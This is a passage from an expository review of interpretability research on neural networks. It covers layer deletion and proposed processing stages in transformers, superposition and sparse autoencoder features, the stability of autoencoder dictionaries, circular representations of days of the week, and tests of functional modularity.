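Deleting a layer tests whether a network needs it, which probes cannot do. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated Veit and colleagues' deletion experiment in a transformer, which apparently no one had done before. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other made predictions very slightly worse.

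Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger study on four GPT-2 models and four from another open family, Pythia. When they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining, the models' top prediction for the next word stayed the same in 72 to 95 per cent of cases. Changes at the two ends of the network did the most damage. Deleting or moving the first layer left every model without a clear top prediction. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deletion, which suggests that the order of some operations matters little.

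To interpret this pattern, Lad and colleagues added evidence from three more families of models. One of their methods, the *logit lens*, applies the network's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. They proposed four stages of processing.

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining the pieces of words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby positions, and some heads connect the pieces of long words |
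| Feature engineering | Building up meaning from context | Probes are best at distinguishing the senses of a word, such as "bank", in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into candidates for the next word | From about halfway, more units raise the probability of particular words, and the logit lens moves towards the final prediction |
| Residual sharpening | Removing unwanted features and candidates | Units that lower the probability of particular words are most common in the last layers |

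The third stage has some further support. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next piece of text would be "-ing", using units that raise or lower the probability of particular words. Probes using groups of these units did better than probes using only one, and sometimes better than the model itself. One would expect this if many units contribute partial evidence to a prediction.

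The evidence for detokenization is less direct than the deletion results suggest. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer extends the *embedding*, the initial list of numbers for each piece of text, using only the current piece. They place the joining of neighbouring pieces just after this layer. The disastrous effect of deleting the first layer therefore shows that it is unusual, but isn't evidence that it joins pieces of words. "Sharpening" is also a doubtful name for the last stage in some models. In Pythia, the prediction sometimes became less certain in the final layers, as if they were correcting overconfidence.

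Neighbouring layers had similar activity within blocks, and activity changed more between blocks. This is better evidence for grouping the middle layers into stages than the network's ability to tolerate their deletion. Two layers doing unrelated jobs could each be dispensable, so tolerating deletion doesn't show that they share a stage. It also doesn't show that a deleted layer was doing nothing, since later parts of the network can sometimes compensate for the damage.

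### How later layers use earlier ones

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested directly how much layers depend on one another, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They defined a layer's contribution cₗ as the change that it makes to the residual stream. They then skipped an earlier layer and measured the relative change in the contributions of the later ones:

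change = ‖cₗ − c̄ₗ‖ / ‖cₗ‖

Here c̄ₗ is the contribution of layer l when the earlier layer is skipped, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In the Newton network, skipping the first layer changes the second layer's contribution from −0.0833 to 0.5, a relative change of 7. If the layers were independent, the change would be close to zero.

On school mathematics problems, the layers in the first half of Llama strongly affected later ones. Layers in the second half had little effect on each other, but skipping them did affect the model's next-word prediction. These later layers seem to refine the prediction by adding nearly independent corrections, which is closer to the ensemble account than to Newton's method.

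Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping most layers in the second half of the network had hardly any effect. These layers therefore mainly helped predict the next word rather than computing results for use later in the text.

Near the middle of the network, contributions became smaller relative to the residual stream, and they stayed smaller except in the last few layers. At about the same depth, they went from tending to cancel part of what was already in the stream to tending to reinforce it. Some decline in relative size is expected because the stream grows as layers add to it, but steady growth alone would not produce a sudden drop.

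If Llama solved problems step by step through its layers, harder problems should make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in mathematics problems of increasing difficulty or in questions that needed more steps of reasoning. They used only 20 examples for each level, so they might have missed a small effect. When they trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps in a calculation did use more depth. Llama's fixed use of depth may therefore come from its training, since not every transformer has to work this way.

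They also compared two Qwen models of different depths, which they treated as independently trained. For each pair of layers, they fitted a linear map to predict the deeper model's activity from the shallower model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as those halfway through each model. The deeper model therefore seems to spread much the same processing over more layers. If each layer were a separate stage, it should instead have had extra stages with no counterpart in the shallower model. Tenney and colleagues had seen a similar stretching between the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

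### Repeating layers

If several layers refine the same estimate, running them again might improve it further, as a fourth step would in Newton's method. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tests for this refinement by running a chosen range of layers more than once in an ordinary trained model, without changing its weights. The method has to blend old and new states to keep the repeated changes from becoming unstable, whereas the Newton network can run another pass without adjustment.

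Looped models differ in how much of the network they repeat. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes several that repeat only a middle block, with separate layers before and after it. These include Huginn, which was designed for looping, and Looped-Qwen3, which repeats middle layers of an existing model. Such designs fit the finding that the middle of a language model tolerates changes better than the ends. But Ouro repeats its full stack, so a looped model can work without separate first and last layers.

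Training can make repeating layers more useful. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) took layers from existing models, repeated a block of them during further training, and reported better results on reasoning tasks. In *One Model, Two Paths*, Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) found that training a model to do well when its middle layers run again can make it worse when they run once. Training on both outputs greatly reduced this decline. This suggests that the layers did not already carry out one repeatable step before the extra training, since a single Newton layer works equally well however many times one plans to run it.

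*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the stages seen in ordinary models recur within each pass of such loops, and that models converted from ordinary ones keep the stages of their originals, although Huginn is an exception. A layer in these loops therefore takes part in the same stage several times during one calculation. Identifying the current step requires knowing both the layer and the pass, much as one needs to know both the place and the time of activity in V1.

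### Sharp and gradual boundaries

Csordás and colleagues found that the effect of each layer on later positions drops abruptly near the middle of Llama, but many of the changes that Lad and colleagues measured were gradual. For example, attention to nearby words fell slowly with depth. The two results are compatible because a layer's effect on later positions can drop suddenly even while attention spreads gradually to more distant words.

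*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied transformers that make predictions from tables of data and found that activity changed gradually within blocks of layers and much more between blocks. The paper interprets the blocks as signs of processing stages, but argues that the stages can overlap because several layers do similar work. It also found that these stages are in different parts of the network than the stages in language models.

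Averages can also make a boundary look more gradual than it is. Suppose a model suddenly starts to settle on its next word at layer 10 for easy text and at layer 30 for difficult text. The average would show a gradual change between those layers. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many words may hide effects specific to certain kinds of words. The Toronto example shows that the order of processing can also differ between sentences, so a boundary in the average may not exist in any single calculation.

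### Which stages are robust

One of the most robust findings is that the first layer is special. This holds in residual image networks, in every language model that Lad and colleagues tested, and in most of the models for tables. Two of the table models tolerated the loss of early layers better, perhaps because they produce strong features before the first transformer layer. The first layer's function is less certain. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) studied transformers on controlled problems where the network has to narrow down a set of hypotheses. The first layer set up the hypotheses, the middle layers eliminated those that did not fit, and the late layers made the estimate more precise. Deleting heads in the first layer was catastrophic here as well, but setting up hypotheses is quite different from extending an embedding.

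The shift towards the prediction in late layers is also well supported. Logit-lens measurements alone would be weak evidence, because the last layer agrees with the model's output by definition and earlier layers are likely to approach it. The experiments on later positions in the text are stronger evidence, because the method does not require late layers to matter only for the current word. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) found a similar division in a transformer trained on artificial text with a known hidden structure. The most deeply hidden information was in the middle of the network, and the second half gradually refined the prediction. This division had not yet developed early in training, when only the first layers were active and used statistics of two or three neighbouring symbols.

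The middle stage depends much more on the measure. Lad and colleagues identify it with building features, mainly because probes work best there. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* discusses another scheme, which divides the process into mixing information between positions, compressing the residual stream and refining the prediction. It did not find consistent compression in looped models. It also notes that mixing, measured by how evenly attention spreads over the available positions, often peaks early but can be high in the middle layers of Llama models. A researcher who defined the stages by mixing could therefore place them differently from one who used probes.

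The division of the late layers into ensembling and sharpening is even less secure. It depends largely on counts of units that raise or lower the probability of words, and the three-part scheme combines the two into one stage of refinement. The units may really differ in this way, but that does not yet show that the network finishes ensembling before it starts sharpening.

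## Whether features correspond to single units

A layer may have thousands of units, so someone who knows a network's stages may still know little about what each unit does. The simplest hypothesis is that each unit represents one *feature*, meaning a property of the input or an intermediate variable. If so, a researcher could list a network's features by examining its units one at a time, and could remove a feature by setting its unit's activation to zero.

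### Selective and polysemantic units

The best cases come from networks that process images. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) credits Chris Olah and colleagues with the first work of this kind, in 2020. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found that it combines features for lines into detectors for curves. If one unit responds only to curves, then a single component fills that role, just as the heating element in a kettle fills the role of heating the water.

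Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a unit responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, its activity alone doesn't show which is in the picture, and removing it would damage recognition of both. Researchers had hoped to use single units or attention heads as the basic parts of an explanation, but polysemantic units made this impractical, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

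The number of specialised units depends partly on the simple function that each unit applies to its sum. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology. They compared a task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with a task of reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. With softplus, a smoothed version of the function that turns negative sums into zero, 74 per cent of units specialised in one of the two tasks. With tanh, which squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1, only 30 per cent did. The tasks were the same in both cases, so a lack of specialised units can reflect an engineer's choice of function more than the nature of the work. (The tanh networks still had separate subspaces for the two tasks.)

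### Features as directions

The main alternative is that a feature is a *direction* in a layer's activity. If x is the list of a layer's activities and v is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, the strength of the feature is the weighted sum

v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

A feature that corresponds to a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

A layer of two units can represent one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (0.8, −0.6). If the first feature has a strength of 5 and the second is absent, the activity is (3, 4). The weighted sum for the first feature is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and for the second it is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. Both units respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. Polysemantic units are therefore not enough to show that a layer represents more features than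 it has units.

### Three features in two dimensions

A layer of n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. Nelson Elhage and colleagues argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks can represent more features than this by letting their directions overlap slightly. Engels and colleagues restate the idea as a sum. The activity is

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

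where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, most strengths are zero on any one input, and there are many more features than dimensions. The product of any two directions, vᵢ·vⱼ, is small.

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

- v₁ = (1, 0)
- v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rectifier, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns these into the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, each has a sum of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the third has a sum of −1, which the rectifier sets to zero. The output still shows which features are present, but at half their true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions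 cancel and every sum is zero.

How often this arrangement causes errors depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is active on a proportion p of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on 3p² − 2p³ of inputs. When p is 0.01, this happens on about 3 inputs in 10,000. A network that gave two of the features directions at right angles and left out the third would avoid interference, but it would miss the third feature on 100 inputs in 10,000. When p is 0.5, both arrangements produce errors on half of all inputs, so superposition has no advantage, at least if one counts errors without regard to their size. Superposition helps when features are *sparse*, which here means rarely active.

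If a network uses superposition, it has too few units to give each feature its own. A rotation can't separate the features either, as it could for the two features at right angles. Researchers need a way to find more directions than there are dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network. It takes the activity at one place in the network under study and rewrites it as a combination of a few items from a long list. The items are usually called latents or features, but "element" is used here, because an element is only a candidate for a feature of the original network. A researcher proceeds as follows:

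1. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream at layer 8, and record its activity x on a large amount of text.
2. Calculate a strength for every element, z = σ(Ex + b). Each row of the table of weights E gives one element's weighted sum, b is a list of constants, and σ sets most of the results to zero.
3. Rebuild the activity from the active elements, x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of D is one element's direction, and c is another list of constants.
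4. Adjust E, D, b and c to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z). The first term is the error of the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many elements. A larger λ gives sparser results and a worse reconstruction.
5. Look at the passages on which each element is active, and describe what they have in common. Researchers often have a language model write the description and then test whether it predicts where the element is active.

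In the example with three features, an autoencoder whose three columns were v₁, v₂ and v₃ could rewrite the activity (1, 0) as one active element and two inactive ones. It would recover three features from records of only two numbers each.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Leask and colleagues trained eight on GPT-2's residual stream of 768 numbers. The dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 elements, with only about 35 to 44 active at a time. The error fell steadily as the dictionaries grew, so none was clearly complete.

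### Elements that span several layers

A feature can be present in several layers, because whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there until something cancels it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder works on only one layer, so it can make a feature seem to belong to that layer alone. Separate autoencoders for layers 5, 6 and 7 might each list the same feature, and a researcher would count it three times.

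*Crosscoders*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues described in 2024, avoid this by treating several layers together. A crosscoder calculates a single strength for each element from the activity of all these layers, but uses a separate direction for the element when rebuilding each layer. An element for French text might have directions of length 0 in layer 4, 0.6 in layer 5 and 1 in layer 6. It would then be one feature that appears in layer 5 and grows in layer 6, possibly with a different direction in each. A researcher could say which layers the feature spans but could not assign it to just one.

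A *transcoder*, like an autoencoder, uses a few active elements, but it predicts the output of a block of units from the block's input instead of reconstructing a layer's activity. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each element takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of the blocks in that layer and every later one. Researchers use such elements to draw graphs of how features influence one another.

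These methods can describe a feature as spanning layers, which is shorter than listing near-copies but does not by itself show that the copies function as one thing in the network. Matches between elements of separate autoencoders are independent evidence, but they need careful interpretation. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues matched elements between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose (2025) later reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that all the autoencoders in the collection used for that work had started from the same random numbers. This probably contributed to the good matches.

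### Splitting, composition and absorption

If the elements are the network's real components, they should not depend on the researcher's choices. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be divided further). They tested for completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

Earlier work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues had already shown that dictionary elements can split. A small dictionary had one element for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting alone is fairly harmless, since a coarse division and a finer one can both be correct, like a map of countries and a map of counties.

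Leask and colleagues found that small dictionaries were incomplete, so larger ones do more than subdivide their elements. They tested this by adding elements from a large dictionary to a smaller one. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction should improve if an element adds new information, and get worse if the element duplicates something already there, which is then counted twice. Reconstruction mostly improved when the added element's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary (cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles). Of the 1,536 elements in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's errors were much larger where this element was active.

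The larger dictionaries had a different problem, because the penalty on active elements can favour listing combinations of features instead of the basic features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six elements describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have an element for every combination and describe the blue square with one, so the penalty favours it.

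To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. It had 2,304 elements and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein was rebuilt from elements for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the elements chose the right direction from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The elements also resembled those of small dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2.

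This is good evidence that many elements are not atomic, but the decomposition is far from exact. The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions, so the Einstein element may also represent something specific to Einstein. The result doesn't show that the smaller parts are the real features, because the same kind of method produced them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They still think sparse autoencoders can be useful, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

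*Absorption* is harder to notice than splitting. In an example that Paulo and Belrose credit to David Chanin and colleagues, a dictionary has a general element for words that start with L and a specific element for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". But if the direction for "lion" already includes the information about its first letter, the general element can stay inactive, and the autoencoder uses one fewer active element. The general element then means something like "starts with L, with certain exceptions", but its usual examples don't show the exceptions. A researcher who ablated it to test whether the model uses first letters would not remove the first-letter information for "lion".

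### Different elements from different random starts

Researchers can test whether an autoencoder's dictionary is unique by training again from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 elements, on the same block of units in Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They paired the elements of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, once by incoming weights and once by outgoing directions. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings and had a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

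Only 42 per cent of the elements were shared between the two dictionaries. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 elements, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the elements in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared elements were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it. A description that fits an element well is therefore weak evidence that the element is a unique part of the network. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, since longer training makes absorption more common but makes dictionaries more alike. They conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up the activity but should not be read as a complete list of what the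 model uses.

Earlier work had been more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) tested two random starts and reported that its training runs were robust to the change. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier figures of over 90 per cent for GPT-2, but point out that those dictionaries were smaller and enforced sparsity differently.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the fullest reply so far. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 elements. For each element, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, and the average was about 75 per cent. This is hard to compare with the 42 per cent because the models, dictionary sizes and places in the network differ, and because Gerasimov and colleagues required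 only the outgoing directions to match.

Here, an element counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. The method of enforcing sparsity made a large difference.

| Method | Active elements | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the total strength of elements | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
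| TopK: keep only the k strongest | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK: train for several values of k at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU: learn a threshold for each element | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable method also reconstructs the activity least accurately, so its stability does not always make it the best choice. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. With TopK, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion pieces of text.

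Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable elements damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable elements to make up for their being active less often. The unstable elements tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of stable ones.

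The unstable elements pointed in different directions in different dictionaries, but those directions lay in much the same subspace, so the elements were not simply noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. New autoencoders found the other 80 features almost every time, but each of the 20 in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. Twenty directions in a plane are so crowded that many other sets of directions describe the same activity nearly as well.

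The artificial example is clearer than the evidence from GPT-2. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of dimensionality, the unstable elements in GPT-2 fill roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Agreement between two dictionaries on a subspace that large is less surprising than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable element arises this way.

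They also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the elements could still score well, but the share of elements that reappeared across random starts collapsed. Reappearance is therefore a better test than a plausible description, because it can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. But it cannot show that an element is atomic. If the penalty for active elements favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it will do so from every random start, and the combination will reappear each time.

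### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features may not be single directions. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need two or more dimensions. Any two features can share a plane, so they needed a rule for telling a real two-dimensional feature from a pair of simpler ones. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes divides it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second, because a word usually names only one breed.

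The days of the week are the best-known candidate for an irreducible feature. Number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k on a circle at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of about 0.62, so that coordinate alone can't distinguish them. The two coordinates also depend on each other, since their squares always add up to 1. Moving forward two days from any day is a turn through two sevenths of the circle.

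Engels and colleagues found such circles with sparse autoencoders. Describing a point on a circle with two axes would require two active elements, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so an autoencoder should instead learn many elements that point to different parts of the circle. The researchers therefore grouped elements with similar directions and examined the activity each group reconstructed. Of 1,000 groups for GPT-2, those for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on their combined measure of irreducibility.

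They also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B, a larger language model, 49 problems such as finding the day two days after Monday, and it solved 31. They then moved the day's position on the circle to a different day's position and set the rest of the activity to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity did. GPT-2 has the same kind of circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as expected from guessing, so finding a feature does not show that a model can calculate with it.

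The plane found with an autoencoder at layer 8 of Mistral also worked for intervening at layer 6, where the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the substituted one fell to −2.32. A probe trained in the ordinary way on layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6 (0.03). The intervention is evidence that one feature can extend over several layers.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how autoencoders represent curved features in Llama 3.1 8B, including ages, temperatures, colours and years. All five types of autoencoder spread each curve over many overlapping elements, although in principle a few elements could span the space that contains the curve and be active together at every point on it. No single element represented the year; some were active on years with the same last digit, while others carried information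 about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues use this to defend the method against some of the criticism. If a feature is a curve, different sets of elements can cover it equally well, so two dictionaries that differ might both be right. This is a plausible reply for features known to be curved, but it implies that the single element is the wrong unit, and researchers still have to find out which elements belong together. Engels and colleagues relied on similarity of direction, which turned out to be a poor guide in this model. Elements that tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, gave clearer groups, although Bhalla and colleagues regard this as an unreliable stopgap until there are methods that look for curves directly.

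### A circle or seven points

Engels and colleagues had some evidence that Mistral represents values between the seven days of the week. A smooth curve drawn through the seven points would not show this, but the phrase "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activity towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this kind of test in Llama 3.1 8B with clock times. The shifts were real but never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. The model was then given sentences to complete, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's activity halfway along the circle to Thursday changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in another direction,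 computed from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

The gaps might instead represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the two days became more equally likely, the activity moved towards the centre of the circle by 21 to 27 per cent and stayed close to the line for one of the two days. These lines are the "spokes" of the paper's title.

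They also moved the activity round the circle at layer 2 in equal steps and measured the effect at layer 28. The effect changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, as expected if there were seven separate states. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes in a similar experiment, but they intervened close to the output, which left few later layers to turn a gradual change into a sudden one.

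The sensitivity measurements are the weakest evidence, because part of their pattern comes from the model's scores for the day names as output words. The results for time and uncertainty do not depend on these measurements. But the days of the week are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether colours, which vary continuously, would behave the same way.

Their result is also consistent with most of Engels and colleagues' claim, because the definition of an irreducible feature does not require continuous values. Seven points on a circle still need two dimensions, and Mistral's answer changes when a researcher moves the activity from one point to another.

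## Whether functions form separate modules

Even if few features have their own unit, a network's functions might still be separate at a larger scale. The usual term for this is "modularity", which has two meanings. A network is *structurally modular* if its units form groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. It is *functionally modular* if someone can disrupt either of two functions without disrupting the other. A network can have either kind of modularity without the other.

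### Two modules with one task

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structural modularity produces specialised functions. They joined two modules into small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back in at each time step. In the first experiment, each module had 25 densely connected units and received a picture of one handwritten digit. If both digits were odd or both were even, the network had to answer with one of the two digits, and otherwise with the other. The task suits a division of labour because each module can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

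Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules. A common measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the connections inside the groups with the number expected if the units were connected at random. For these networks it works out as

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible connection is present, and it approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between the modules disappear. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to a p of 0.11, or about 69 connections each way.

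They measured specialisation in three ways:

- *Probing*: train a probe to recognise each digit from one module's activity.
- *Ablation*: train a readout to recognise each digit from both modules, then blank out one module and measure the loss of accuracy.
- *Correlation*: keep one digit the same, change the other, and measure how similar the module's activity remains.

Each method gives a module one score for its own digit and one for the other digit. Béna and Goodman rescale both scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 1, then subtract the second from the first to get the module's specialisation. If chance is 10 per cent and a probe reads a module's own digit with 95 per cent accuracy and the other with 77 per cent, the specialisation is (0.95 − 0.77)/0.9, or 0.2.

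All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q came close to its maximum. Béna and Goodman's earlier version from 2021, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, which used 100 units in each module, concluded that a network with fairly high structural modularity could have "almost no functional modularity whatsoever". This is probably because dozens of connections can carry far more than the one bit the task requires, and training doesn't discourage the modules from sharing extra information.

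Modules also specialised more when they were small, when they had few connections between them, and when each received only its own digit. If both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and they specialised at about the point where one module was too small to recognise both. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because identifying one then usually identified the other.

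Specialisation also changed while a network was working, as the role of V1 activity seems to. When there were many connections between the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. If the pictures were noisy, it kept falling, presumably because each new view gave the modules more information to exchange. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules specialised in it until the second appeared.

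The networks were tiny, and the measures can miss some kinds of specialisation. For instance, when each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied information. Béna and Goodman suggest that this is also a division of labour, although it scores low on their measures of specialisation because the deciding module can predict both digits. Still, these networks are a clear case in which a structural division exists but the expected functional division is weak, and one such case is enough for the main result.

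### Two functions in the same two units

For the opposite case, consider a layer with two units that carries two quantities, a and b:

h₁ = (a + b)/√2

h₂ = (a − b)/√2

Later parts of the network recover the quantities by combining the units, as a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Each quantity affects both units and each readout uses both of them, so the wiring has no modular structure.

Suppose a is 3 and b is 1, so h₁ is about 2.83 and h₂ is about 1.41. Setting h₁ to zero changes the readout of a from 3 to 1 and the readout of b from 1 to −1. Setting h₂ to zero makes both readouts 2. An experimenter who ablated single units would find that each affects both functions, and might conclude that the network cannot separate them.

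Suppose we instead remove the direction (1, 1)/√2. The strength of the activity along it is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which equals a. Subtracting that component leaves (b/√2, −b/√2), or about (0.71, −0.71), so the readout of a falls to 0 while the readout of b stays at 1. Removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 does the reverse, so the two functions show a perfect double dissociation even though neither has a unit of its own.

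### Three tests for separate functions

Saha and colleagues turned this idea into three tests. Each test looks for a table of numbers M that converts a layer's activity h into new coordinates, z = Mh. The coordinates fall into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and one for whatever remains. The tests differ in what M may do:

- A *permutation* only reorders the units, so the functions must use different units.
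- A *rotation* turns the axes but keeps them at right angles, which is enough to separate a and b in the example above.
- An *invertible map* can also stretch and skew the axes, provided that one can undo the change.

The third test might be necessary when a and b lie along directions that are not at right angles. Suppose a lies along (1, 0) and b along (0.8, 0.6), so the activity (h₁, h₂) is (a + 0.8b, 0.6b). No rotation can put one axis along each direction, but the map (h₁ − 4h₂/3, h₂/0.6) gives (a, b), and an experimenter can then set either one to zero without affecting the other. The tests are nested, since reordering the axes is a special case of rotating them and every rotation is an invertible map.

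Saha and colleagues applied the tests to their 256-unit networks, which they had trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They adjusted M until a simple readout could produce each task's answers from its own block. Then they ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, and converted the remaining coordinates back into unit activity. Their dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended losses, with negative results counted as zero. If zeroing block A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, and zeroing block B lowers it by 50 on task B and 5 on task A, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

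The first two columns below show scores for responding opposite to a stimulus and for choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The last column comes from a separate set of ten tanh networks, which received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report the one a signal indicated.

| Test | Softplus network | Tanh network | Motion and colour networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 0.59 | 0.00 | Near 0 |
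| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 | Near 0 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

In the tanh network, ablating the most specialised units for one task harmed the other task so much that the score was zero. A search for a better assignment of units raised it only to 0.08. But the other two tests show that the two tasks depend on largely separate subspaces, although earlier researchers had taken the lack of specialised units in such networks to mean a lack of modular structure.

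The scores depend on how well the search for M works. In the softplus network, the invertible map scored slightly lower than the rotation, though with a perfect search it would have scored at least as high. A low score may therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the functions are inseparable.

The high scores also come from only one pair of tasks, chosen because they share no computation. Saha and colleagues then compared the task of choosing the stronger stimulus with two variants of it, one with a delay and one with other stimuli to ignore. The best score was 0.05 in the softplus network and almost zero in the tanh network. Such low scores would be expected if the network uses the same comparison for both tasks in a pair, since damage to it would impair both. A network can therefore be modular for some pairs of functions and not for others.

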